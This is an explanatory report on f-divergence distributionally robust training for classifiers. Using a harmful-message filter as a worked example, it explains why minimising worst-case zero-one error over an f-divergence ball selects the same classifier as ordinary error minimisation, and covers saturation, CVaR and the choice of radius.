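# Does f-divergence distributionally robust training make deployed classifiers robust to distribution shift?

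## What is f-divergence robust training, and what is it meant to protect against?

f-divergence distributionally robust training, or f-DRO, is a way of fitting a machine-learning model to the worst case over a whole collection of data distributions. Ordinary training fits the model to a single distribution. The purpose of f-DRO is protection against distribution shift: the data a model meets in use often differ from the data it learned from, and its accuracy can fall badly when they do. The name comes from the f-divergence, a family of measures of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which sets how large a shift the method allows for.

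### Classifiers, losses and shift

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants a filter that marks each incoming message as harmful or harmless. Staff label a few thousand past messages by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the filter's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, usually written θ) to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Once the filter is live, the company cares about its error rate, the share of messages it gets wrong. The error rate equals the average zero-one loss, which is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one.

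Hardly anyone trains on the zero-one loss, because a tiny change in θ usually changes no predictions, so the error rate stays the same and gives no indication of which way to adjust θ. Training instead uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. The most familiar is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A filter that gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1 on that message. At 55% the loss is about 0.6, and at 33% about 1.1. With two categories, any loss above 0.69 means that the wrong label had the higher probability, so the prediction was wrong.

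Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the θ with the lowest average surrogate loss on the training data. This is sensible if next year's messages resemble last year's. But the messages or their correct labels may change, which is called distribution shift. The company may launch in a new country, or users may take up new slang, so that different messages arrive. The company may also revise its policy so that a message it used to accept now counts as harmful, in which case the correct labels can change even if the messages stay the same.

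If the company knew what the new mix of messages would look like, it could weight its old data to resemble that mix and train on the weighted data. Usually it does not know. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) address this problem in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, along with the related problem that a good average can hide poor performance on a minority, as with speech recognisers that fail on less common accents. To address both, they train against every distribution within a set distance of the training data.

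### Measuring the distance

Write P for the training distribution and Q for some other distribution. For each possible example, take the ratio t of its probability under Q to its probability under P. A ratio of 3 means that the example is three times as common under Q. An f-divergence passes each ratio through a convex function f with f(1) = 0, so that leaving an example's probability alone costs nothing, and averages the results over P:

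D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(q/p) ]

Different choices of f charge differently for the same change.

| Divergence | f(t) | Charge for tripling an example's probability | Charge for removing the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t ln t − t + 1 | 1.30 | 1 |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)²/2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cressie–Read, order k | (tᵏ − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)) | 6 when k = 4 | 1/k |

The Cressie–Read family includes chi-square (k = 2) and KL (the limit as k approaches 1). A larger k penalizes large ratios more heavily, which shrinks the set of distributions within a given divergence. Conventions vary, so radii from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), omits the ½ from the chi-square, so a radius of 0.5 in the convention used here is a radius of 1 in the survey's.

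The f-divergence ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Robust training looks for the parameters with the lowest worst-case average loss over that ball:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[ loss(θ) ]

Researchers describe this as a game in which a learner picks θ, then an imaginary adversary sees θ and picks the Q in the ball that gives the learner the highest expected loss. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only the training distribution, so the problem reduces to ordinary training.

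### What the adversary can do

The adversary can only change how much each example counts. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show this by writing the worst-case loss as a weighted average over the training data, where example i has weight rᵢ. The weights must be non-negative and average 1, and the average of f(rᵢ) must not exceed ρ.

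Reweighting the training data cannot add examples that the data lack. If the training messages contain no Portuguese, neither does any distribution in the ball around them. For KL and chi-square, this follows from the formula, because the divergence is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to something impossible under P. It does not follow for a few other divergences, such as total variation, so researchers usually impose the restriction separately. Wasserstein distances, which are not f-divergences, do allow new examples, but Duchi and Namkoong note that the resulting problems are computationally harder.

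The adversary weights each message in the data together with its label, so it can change which messages are common and how often a given kind of message is labeled "harmful".

Suppose the filter has ten training messages. It classifies six correctly by a wide margin, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 each. It classifies two correctly by a narrow margin, with a loss of 0.6 each, and two incorrectly, with a loss of 1.1 each. The average loss is 0.4 and the error rate is 20%. The losses have a variance of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

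Now give the adversary a chi-square ball of radius 0.5. As long as no weight hits zero, its best move is to raise each weight in proportion to how far that message's loss lies above the average:

rᵢ = 1 + √(2ρ) × (lossᵢ − average) / (standard deviation)

With ρ = 0.5 the square root equals 1, and the weights come out as follows.

| Messages | Loss on each | Prediction | Weight on each | Contribution to the worst-case average |
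|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | right | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.6 | right, narrowly | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.1 | wrong | 2.75 | 0.605 |

The weights sum to 10, so they average 1 as required. The average of (rᵢ − 1)²/2 is exactly 0.5, the maximum allowed to the adversary. The worst-case average loss is 0.8, double the ordinary average loss.

Under these same weights, the two misclassified messages make up 55% of the data, up from 20%. The error rate can go higher within the ball, because this adversary was maximising cross-entropy and used part of the allowed divergence on the two messages that the filter only narrowly got right. An adversary maximising the zero-one loss would put a weight of 3 on each wrong message and 0.5 on each of the eight right ones. These weights also have a divergence of exactly 0.5, and they raise the error rate to 60%, which is the filter's worst-case error at this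 radius.

### A hard cap on the weights

In one limiting case of the method, a hard cap replaces the gradual penalty on large weights. The adversary can give any example a weight of up to 1/α without penalty, but no more. It maximizes the loss by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until it has used up the total weight. The worst-case loss is then the average loss on the fraction α of the data with the highest losses. This quantity has long been used in finance, where it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

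With α = 0.4, the ceiling for the ten messages is 2.5. The adversary keeps the four messages with the highest losses and drops the other six, so the CVaR is (1.1 + 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.85. At α = 0.2, only the two errors remain and the CVaR is 1.1. At α = 1, the CVaR is the ordinary average loss over all ten.

People often describe robust training as protection for unknown minorities because of CVaR. The average loss on any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data cannot exceed the CVaR at level α, so nobody has to identify the group. Duchi and Namkoong show that every f-divergence objective is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs at different levels α, but add that it is hard to say precisely which group sizes a given ρ corresponds to.

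### Turning the maximum into a minimum

Training has to find the adversary's best response again every time θ changes, and with a million examples that means choosing a million weights. A dual formula, which Duchi and Namkoong take from earlier work in optimisation, replaces this search with a minimisation over just two numbers, λ and η:

worst-case loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E_P[ λ f*((loss − η)/λ) ] + λρ + η }

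Here f*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. For chi-square, f*(s) = ½[(max(s + 1, 0))² − 1].

The formula comes from replacing the adversary's two constraints with penalties. The adversary may exceed the radius, but its objective falls by λ for each unit of divergence and by η for each unit of weight. With no constraint linking the examples, it can choose the ratio t for each one separately to maximise t × (loss − η) − λf(t), and the best value it can reach is λf*((loss − η)/λ). For any λ and η, the total is at least as large as the true worst case, and the best pair makes the two equal.

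So η is a reference level of loss. Examples with loss above η gain weight, those below it lose weight, and those at η keep their original weight. λ controls how sharply the weights respond to loss. A large λ penalizes divergence heavily and keeps all the weights near 1, while a small λ lets the weight concentrate on the examples with the highest loss. At the minimum, λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius.

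For the ten messages, the best values of λ and η are both 0.4. The average of f* is then 0.5, and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, matching the direct calculation. A poorly chosen pair, such as λ = 1 and η = 0.4, gives 0.98, a valid but loose upper limit. Since λ = 0.4, widening the ball from 0.50 to 0.51 would raise the worst-case loss by about 0.004.

The training algorithm can minimise over θ, λ and η together. Alternatively, it can compute the adversary's weights at each step and adjust θ to reduce the weighted loss, which amounts to ordinary training with extra emphasis on the examples where the model's loss is currently highest.

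### Two purposes

Researchers have used this same mathematics for two quite different ends, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One purpose is to correct for a finite sample. A few thousand messages represent the distribution they came from imperfectly, so a model can look better on the sample than it really is. A small ball around the sample will contain the true distribution with high probability, so the worst case over the ball gives a cautious estimate of the true average loss. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, built their sets this way, as statistical confidence regions. The radius can then be calculated, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows. If the messages fall into ten types, their formula gives a 95% radius of about 8.46/N for the chi-square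 divergence, which is 0.0085 for a thousand messages and 0.000085 for a hundred thousand. With the same mix of losses as in the ten-message example, the worst-case loss would be 0.45 at the larger radius and 0.405 at the smaller one, against an ordinary average of 0.4. The correction vanishes with enough data, as it should, because this use of the method assumes that the true distribution stays the same.

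The other purpose is to protect against a real change between training and deployment. Collecting more of last year's data doesn't make next year's data any more like it, so the radius stays fixed as the sample grows. In the example, the worst-case loss at ρ = 0.5 is 0.8 whether there are a thousand messages or a hundred million. A fixed radius is much harder to choose, because no statistical formula supplies it. From here on, this report covers only the fixed-radius use.

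Robust training picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over the ball. If the deployment distribution lies inside the ball, the model's average loss there cannot exceed that worst-case loss. As Duchi and Namkoong note, this does not guarantee that the robust model will beat the ordinary one on the shift that actually happens, which may be nothing like the worst case.

### Where the method came from

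Kuhn and colleagues trace the general idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For decades, most work of this kind described the possible distributions by such summary figures. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so the worst case was often one that the available data would have ruled out.

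*Robust Supervised Learning* (Bagnell, 2005) proposed training machine learning models against bounded changes in the test distribution, using an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods. Bagnell was concerned with distribution shift in fields such as robotics and medical diagnosis. Ben-Tal and colleagues came from operations research and had stock-ordering and investment problems in mind. They showed that the worst case can be computed efficiently for most commonly used divergences.

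Speed on large data sets remained an obstacle. In 2016 Namkoong and Duchi, in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, reported that the standard training algorithm for large data sets tends to fail on the dual formula, because its estimates vary wildly as λ approaches zero. They had the learner and the adversary take turns instead, which needs little more computation per step than ordinary training. Their aim was the finite-sample correction, with a radius of ρ/n for n examples. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later made the amount of computation independent of training set size for fixed-radius problems too, by letting the adversary reweight small random batches. They trained linear classifiers this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

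Early results for the fixed-radius version looked encouraging. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points with a tenth of the labels flipped, using a radius of 0.5. They then rotated the true boundary between the two classes to imitate a shift. Without rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average hinge loss, which is a surrogate for classification error. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most cautious of the robust classifiers had the lowest loss.

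People who deploy a classifier want it to make fewer mistakes, and lowering a surrogate loss is only a means to that. Hu and colleagues observed that most of the theory behind f-DRO assumed the same continuous loss in training and testing, whereas classifiers are trained on one loss and tested on another that counts errors. In their 2018 paper, they asked whether training against the worst case in an f-divergence ball makes a classifier any more robust than ordinary training does when robustness is measured by errors.

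## Why does the classifier with the lowest worst-case error turn out to be the ordinary one?

If robustness means a low worst-case error over an f-divergence ball, no classifier is more robust than the one that makes the fewest errors on the training distribution. Hu and colleagues proved this for every f-divergence and every radius. When each prediction counts as either right or wrong, the highest error an adversary can produce by reweighting the data depends only on how many errors the classifier makes.

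### The theorem

Fix a training distribution, an f-divergence and a radius ρ above zero. Write R(θ) for the ordinary error rate of the classifier with parameters θ, and R_adv(θ) for its worst-case error, the highest error rate it has on any distribution in the ball. Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues compares any two classifiers, θ₁ and θ₂:

- If R_adv(θ₁) < 1, then R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).
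- If R_adv(θ₁) = 1, then every θ₂ with R(θ₂) ≥ R(θ₁) also has R_adv(θ₂) = 1.

So ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Once a classifier's worst-case error reaches 100% (saturation), every classifier with more errors ties with it. The worst-case ranking then may not separate a better classifier from a worse one, but it never places the worse one higher.

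The theorem holds for any model, including linear classifiers and deep networks, and for two categories or a thousand. It also holds for both the true training distribution and a finite training set, where averages over the examples replace the expectations.

### The proof

We consider one classifier with an error rate p strictly between 0 and 1. (A classifier with no errors has a worst-case error of 0, because reweighting correct predictions cannot make any of them wrong.) Every example has a loss of 0 or 1, so the adversary's objective, the weighted average loss, is the share q of the total weight that is on the errors. Moving weight among the errors, or among the correct examples, does not change q.

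Any weighting the adversary might choose can be evened out by giving every error the average weight of the errors and every correct example the average weight of the correct examples. The weights are still non-negative and still average 1, and q is unchanged. The divergence does not increase, by Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, the value of f at an average is never more than the average of the values of f. Uneven weights within either group can therefore increase the divergence without increasing the error rate.

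In the ten-message filter, the adversary that maximised cross-entropy gave two of the eight right messages a weight of 1.5 and the other six a weight of 0.25. If all eight instead have the same weight, 0.5625, the wrong messages still carry 55% of the total weight, but the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The adversary can use the difference to raise the weight of each wrong message to 3, which brings the error rate to 60%.

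An adversary that wants errors therefore needs only two numbers, one weight for all the errors and one for all the correct examples. If the errors make up a fraction p of the data and have to carry a share q of the weight, each error has weight q/p and each correct example has weight (1 − q)/(1 − p). The divergence of this weighting is

p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The worst-case error is the largest q, up to 1, that keeps this expression within ρ. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives the same averaging argument in a few lines and treats the result as a function of p alone, written here as Q(p). The expression contains only the error rate, the radius and the divergence, so the worst-case error does not depend on which messages the filter gets wrong, how confident it was, or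 whether the errors cluster in one kind of message.

It remains to show that Q(p) rises with p. Suppose the adversary can raise a classifier's error rate from p to q, with q below 1, and compare a classifier with a higher ordinary error rate, p′. If p′ is at least q, the second classifier's worst-case error exceeds q, because any positive radius lets the adversary raise the error rate at least slightly above p′ (unless p′ is already 100%). If p′ lies between p and q, Hu and colleagues show that reaching q from p′ uses at most a fraction (q − p′)/(q − p) of the radius. The adversary can use the rest to raise the error rate above q.

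With the chi-square divergence, for instance, the adversary needs a radius of exactly 0.5 to raise the error rate from 20% to 60%. Raising it from 25% to 60% takes a radius of only 0.33, and with a radius of 0.5 the adversary can raise it from 25% to 68%.

### The chi-square formula

For chi-square, the expression above simplifies. The errors contribute (q − p)²/(2p) to the divergence and the correct examples contribute (q − p)²/(2(1 − p)). Together that makes

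(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Setting this equal to ρ and solving for q gives

Q(p) = p + √(2ρp(1 − p))

The formula holds below saturation, which for chi-square means an error rate under 1/(1 + 2ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the formula is p + √(p(1 − p)) and applies to any classifier with an error rate below 50%.

The table gives the worst-case error of three classifiers whose ordinary error rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. The worst-case error under KL divergence has no comparably simple formula, so the values in that row come from solving for q numerically.

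| Divergence and radius | 5% ordinary error | 10% ordinary error | 20% ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.01 | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 15% | 23% | 38% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 1 | 36% | 52% | 77% |
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 66% |

The worst-case error depends heavily on the radius and on the divergence, but the order of the three classifiers is the same in every row. No radius makes a different classifier the most robust. Even at ρ = 0.01, where the adversary can barely disturb the data, the classifier with 5% errors has the lowest worst-case error of the three, and a larger radius can only add ties to this order.

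The variance of the zero-one loss is p(1 − p), so Q(p) is the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation. The worst-case cross-entropy of the ten-message filter had the same form, with an average of 0.4 plus a standard deviation of 0.4. Robust training can help when a model can accept a slightly higher average loss in return for losses that vary less. This is possible with cross-entropy, because two models with the same average loss can have very different spreads. It isn't possible with the zero-one loss, because the error rate determines the standard deviation, which is exactly 30% for any classifier with an error rate of 10%.

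### The same result for CVaR

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved the corresponding result for CVaR, where a hard cap of 1/α on each weight replaces the divergence. Here the worst-case error is

min(1, p/α)

If the error rate p is less than α, the adversary gives every error the maximum weight, and the worst-case error is p/α. If p is α or more, the adversary can put all the weight on errors, and the worst-case error is 100%.

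For the ten-message filter with α = 0.4, the formula gives 0.2/0.4 = 50%. A direct count agrees, since two of the four messages with the highest losses are wrong. At the same α, classifiers with error rates of 5% and 10% have worst-case errors of 12.5% and 25%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that any classifier with the lowest average zero-one loss also has the lowest CVaR. If that lowest average loss is below α, the two measures have exactly the same best classifiers. They call this "a very pessimistic result" because it leaves no hope of beating ordinary training on this measure with a better learning algorithm.

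The CVaR identity also gives a quick check on the general theorem. Every f-divergence objective is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs. Each CVaR either rises with p or stays level at 100%, so no mixture of them can fall as p grows, and neither can the worst case over those mixtures.

### Earlier results on chance constraints

Aigner-Horev and colleagues trace the central idea back to operations research, where planners often work with a chance constraint, a requirement that something go right with at least a given probability. An investor might require that a portfolio meet its target return 95% of the time. If the investor doesn't trust the estimated probabilities, they can require the constraint to hold for every distribution within some distance of the estimate.

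In *Ambiguous Probabilistic Programs* (2013), Zhaolin Hu, Hong and So showed that minimizing the worst-case probability of a bad event reduces to minimizing its probability under the original estimate. A wrong prediction is one such event, so their result already implies that a classifier with the fewest errors has the lowest worst-case error. (Weihua Hu, the lead author of the 2018 theorem, is a different person.)

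The proof uses the dual formula instead of averaging the weights. With a zero-one loss and fixed λ and η, the formula gives an upper limit on the worst-case error that is a straight line in p and never slopes downward. The true worst-case error at each p is the lowest of all these lines, so it can't fall as p increases. The lowest of many straight lines is also a concave curve, so if it levels off, it has to stay level. Since the curve ends at 100% when p is 100%, it can be flat only where it has already reached 100%. This also gives the strict ordering in the 2018 theorem.

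Hu, Hong and So also allowed hard limits on the weights, alone or combined with several divergences, so their result covers CVaR, which is defined by a cap on the weights.

Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, showed that the worst-case version of a chance constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a stricter tolerance. For chi-square divergence, their formula for the new tolerance is the inverse of Q(p). When ρ = 0.5, keeping the worst-case error at or below 40% requires an ordinary error rate of at most 10%, which agrees with the table, and keeping it at or below 5% requires at most about 0.23%. For variation distance, which averages |t − 1| over the data, the tolerance drops by half the radius. The adversary therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate of every classifier that makes some errors, as long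 as the total stays below 100%.

Engineers still use this kind of rescaling. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, apply it to problems they solve by sampling. Shapiro, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, discusses a more general property called law invariance, under which the worst case depends only on the loss's distribution under the reference distribution. For a zero-one loss, the single number p determines that distribution.

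Hu and colleagues added the application to classifiers in 2018. They found that on classification error, the measure that matters most to users, f-DRO cannot select a different classifier from ordinary error counting. They described this result as surprising, and it was, given what people expected of f-DRO.

### Choosing a classifier

Suppose a company wants the most robust filter from some family, such as all the filters that one neural network could represent. If the best filter in the family has a worst-case error below 100%, then the filters with the lowest worst-case error are exactly the ones with the lowest ordinary error. If even the best filter has a worst-case error of 100%, every filter in the family ties. In both cases, as Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out, every classifier that minimises the number of training errors also minimises the worst-case error on the training set.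 Anyone who could minimise the number of errors directly would have no use for the robust version. (The two goals may still require different amounts of data, because a small difference between two low error rates can become a much larger difference in the worst case.)

Companies usually can't minimise the number of errors directly, so they train on surrogate losses. But they do count errors when they choose between trained models, and there the theorem applies exactly. Most training methods have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts. A common one is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages the model from memorising its training data. Companies usually train a model at each of several settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

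A company worried about distribution shift might instead keep the model with the lowest worst-case error on the held-out data. Suppose three settings give ordinary error rates of 8.0%, 8.4% and 9.6%. At ρ = 0.5 their worst-case errors are about 35%, 36% and 39%, so the company picks the first model, as it would have using ordinary error. Hu and colleagues draw this conclusion about regularisation, and the same reasoning applies to choosing a network architecture, deciding when to stop training, or comparing filters from two suppliers. As long as the company computes ordinary and worst-case error on the same data, using the worst-case error can't change its choice, except by making candidates tie.

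In their experiments, Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training with f-DRO and with a variant that protects named groups. They left the worst-case error over the ball out of their main results because it would have ranked the methods in the same order as the ordinary error.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires a loss with only two values, an adversary that can weight errors and correct examples separately, and a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. If any of these conditions fails, a classifier other than the ordinary one can have the lowest worst-case loss.

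For many real classifiers, some errors cost more than others. Suppose that blocking a harmless message costs a company 1 unit and letting a harmful one through costs 5. One filter wrongly blocks 10% of all messages and lets nothing harmful through. Another never blocks a harmless message, but lets through harmful ones amounting to 2% of all messages. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per message, but the standard deviation is 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so at ρ = 0.5 their worst-case costs are 0.4 and 0.8. If the first filter wrongly blocked 12% of messages, its average cost would be higher than the second's, but its worst-case cost would still be lower. f-DRO would then choose a different filter from ordinary training, and arguably a sensible one.

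Surrogate losses such as cross-entropy take a range of values, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. The ten-message filter has a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.8 at ρ = 0.5 and gets two messages wrong. A filter with a loss of 0.5 on every message has a worst case of 0.5 and gets every message right. A filter with a loss of 0.7 on every message has a worst case of 0.7, but with two categories it gets every message wrong, because it always gives the correct label a probability just under a half. Both filters have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than the original, although the the second makes more mistakes. Training on a surrogate can therefore lead to a different classifier, but the definition doesn't guarantee that this classifier will make fewer mistakes after a shift. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about what such training tends to produce.

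Restricting the adversary also breaks the proof, at the step that evens out the weights. Suppose 90% of the training messages are in English and 10% in Spanish, and the company expects only the mix of languages to change. The adversary must then give every message in the same language the same weight, so it can no longer single out the misclassified ones. The table compares three filters under a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, with and without this restriction.

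| Filter | Error on English | Error on Spanish | Overall error | Worst case, any reweighting | Worst case, language mix only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 55% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 12% | 44% | 12% |

With unrestricted reweighting, A and B are equally robust and C is the worst, as their overall error rates imply. When only the language mix can change, B becomes the worst by a wide margin and C is nearly as good as A. The same can happen with any fixed list of groups, or when the adversary can change which messages arrive but not how a given message should be labelled.

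The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that answer partly at random, since their expected loss on a message can be anywhere between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover Wasserstein balls either, because they allow new examples.

The theorem also concerns only the worst case, while a deployed classifier is used on one particular distribution. If the company launches in a market where half of the messages are in Spanish, and error rates within each language stay the same, filter A will misclassify 10% of messages and filter B 30%. Both had a worst-case error of 40% over the full ball, so the company would have had no reason to choose A on that basis.

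## When is the set of shifts too wide?

Hu and colleagues attribute their result to the zero-one loss and to a set of shifts that is too wide. They consider the set too wide because the adversary can reweight each example independently of all the others, whatever the radius. Shrinking the radius therefore doesn't solve this problem. A radius that is too large is a separate problem, because the set then contains shifts nobody expects.

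### Size and freedom

Suppose the company from the earlier example, whose training messages are 90% English and 10% Spanish, knows that Spanish will rise to 20% and nothing else will change. The chi-square divergence of this shift is 0.056, so the company sets the radius to 0.056. This ball is not too large, since any smaller one would exclude the real shift.

However, the ball also contains every other shift of the same size. Doubling the share of Spanish messages gives the same divergence as doubling the share of any other tenth of the data, and that tenth may be the messages the filter misclassifies. The table shows how this affects the three filters from the earlier language example: A (10% wrong in both languages), B (5% in English, 55% in Spanish) and C (12% in both).

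| Filter | Error before the shift | Error after the shift | Worst-case error over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 23% |

C performs better than B on the actual shift, but it ranks last by both ordinary and worst-case error. It would also rank last by worst-case error at every smaller radius. If the adversary could change only the language mix, ranking by worst-case error would put all three classifiers in the right order, even with an unlimited radius.

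The adversary can also change how often the same input receives each label. Suppose 1% of the training messages are copies of the same joke, and staff marked 10% of the copies harmful and the rest harmless. Raising the harmful share to 90% takes a divergence of only 0.036. A small radius limits how much of the data such changes can affect, but it still allows a reversal in how the joke is labelled. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method is more conservative than most methods for adapting a model to new data, because it allows for joint changes in inputs and labels, not just changes in the inputs.

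Forbidding changes in the labels would not always be enough. If every message appears only once in the training data, the adversary can still pick out the misclassified ones by their text, so the worst-case error on the training set is the same as without the restriction. As Hu and colleagues explain, the proofs assume that nothing ties the weights of different examples together.

### Saturation

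Size causes a different problem. To make a classifier wrong every time, the adversary has to move all the weight onto its errors. If the errors make up a share p of the data, each error then has weight 1/p and each correct example has weight 0. The divergence of this weighting is

p f(1/p) + (1 − p) f(0)

For chi-square this comes to (1/p − 1)/2, and for KL it comes to ln(1/p). The worst-case error is 100% whenever the radius is at least that large. In terms of the error rate, saturation begins at

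- p = 1/(1 + 2ρ) for chi-square
- p = exp(−ρ) for KL

Aigner-Horev and colleagues give a formula for the error rate at which a Cressie–Read ball of order k > 1 and radius ρ saturates, which is (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k − 1)). The table shows this error rate for each ball.

| Radius | KL | Chi-square | Cressie–Read, order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 37% | 33% | 43% |
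| 4.5 | 1.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 20% |

Past this point, classifiers tie on worst-case error, which is a different failure from returning the ordinary classifier. At a chi-square radius of 4.5, a filter that misclassifies 12% of messages and one that misclassifies 60% both have a worst-case error of 100%. If every available classifier has a worst-case error of 100%, an algorithm that minimises it could return any of them, including a filter that marks every message harmless.

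Large radii do occur in practice. Duchi and Namkoong used a chi-square radius of 50 in an experiment on recognising digits. At that radius, saturation begins at an error rate of 1%, and a classifier with a 0.5% error rate has a worst-case error of 71%. Their training objective could still differ between models because it used a logistic loss, which takes a continuous range of values.

With some other losses, even a very large radius gives a sensible answer. Duchi and Namkoong consider data from several hidden groups with different means, where the task is to choose a single point with low squared error. As the CVaR fraction α shrinks towards zero, the robust choice moves from the overall average to the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any group's mean, although the method never uses the group labels. Nothing similar can happen when every loss is 0 or 1, because any classifier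 that makes a mistake has a worst loss of 1.

### Covering every subgroup

One natural way to choose a radius is by the size of the minority that needs protection. Suppose the company wants its filter to work for any group that makes up at least a share α of messages, without having to name the group. If one such group became the whole of the deployment data, each of its messages would have weight 1/α and every other message would have weight 0. These are the same weights as in saturation, with the group in place of the errors. To cover every group of share α or more, a chi-square ball therefore needs a radius of

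ρ = (1/α − 1)/2

With this radius, 1/(1 + 2ρ) equals α, so the ball saturates at an error rate of exactly α. The misclassified messages are themselves a group, so if they make up at least a share α of the data, a set of shifts that covers every group of at least that size must include a deployment consisting only of those messages. This is true of every f-divergence.

For α = 10%, the chi-square radius is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and the KL radius is ln 10, or about 2.3. The table gives the worst-case error for each, along with the CVaR at the same α. CVaR covers these groups more tightly than either ball because it puts a hard cap on the weights.

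| Ordinary error | CVaR, α = 10% | Chi-square, ρ = 4.5 | KL, ρ = ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 8% | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 10% or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CVaR gives lower figures because its adversary can make a message at most ten times as common. The chi-square ball contains every distribution within this cap and many that exceed it. For the filter with 5% errors, the chi-square adversary makes each error about 14 times as common.

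Duchi and Namkoong correctly describe CVaR as protecting every subpopulation above a certain size, but a subpopulation in this sense can be any collection of examples. If a company's filter gets 10% of messages wrong, the company learns nothing by measuring performance on the worst tenth, because that tenth consists of the errors. The company presumably had in mind recognisable groups, such as speakers of a dialect, and any such group will include messages the filter classifies correctly as well as errors.

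### Small radii

When the radius is small, the weights all stay close to 1 and the objective takes a simpler form. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, credit Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong with showing in 2021 that f-divergence robust training then amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on its variance. For the Cressie–Read family, the leading terms are

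average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the loss)

The choice of divergence hardly matters when the radius is small, because every function in the family has nearly the same shape, (t − 1)²/2, near t = 1. At ρ = 0.01, a filter with 10% errors has a worst-case error of 14.2% under chi-square and 14.5% under KL. At ρ = 0.5, the two worst-case errors differ by ten percentage points. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) proves that the worst-case loss under chi-square does not exceed this expression at any radius.

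With the zero-one loss, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so this penalty depends only on the error rate, as the exact chi-square formula does. A smaller radius shrinks the penalty but doesn't change the ranking of the classifiers.

Zhou and Liu suggest adding the variance directly to the training objective as a regulariser. With a loss that counts errors, this could fail badly beyond saturation, where the formula no longer equals the worst case. At ρ = 4.5, the formula gives 140% for a filter that misclassifies 20% of messages, but only 100% for a filter that misclassifies every message.

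### The cost in data

A fixed radius also means that learning takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong study the gap between a trained model's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the family could achieve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gap shrinks with the number of examples n as 1/√n for Cressie–Read divergences of order 2 or more, which is the usual rate in statistics. For an order k between 1 and 2, it shrinks only as n to the power −(1 − 1/k). At k = 1.5, halving the gap takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate.

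They also prove that no method can do better in general. The hard case is a loss that is nearly always zero but occasionally large. The adversary gives these rare large losses more weight, so the learner needs enough examples of them to estimate how often they occur.

The upper bounds in that analysis don't cover the zero-one loss for every family of classifiers. Zhou and Liu point out that the proof requires a finite list of loss functions that approximates all the others uniformly. No such list exists even for classifiers that mark out an interval on a line. Their own proof avoids this requirement but gives a slower rate, n^(−1/4) for chi-square.

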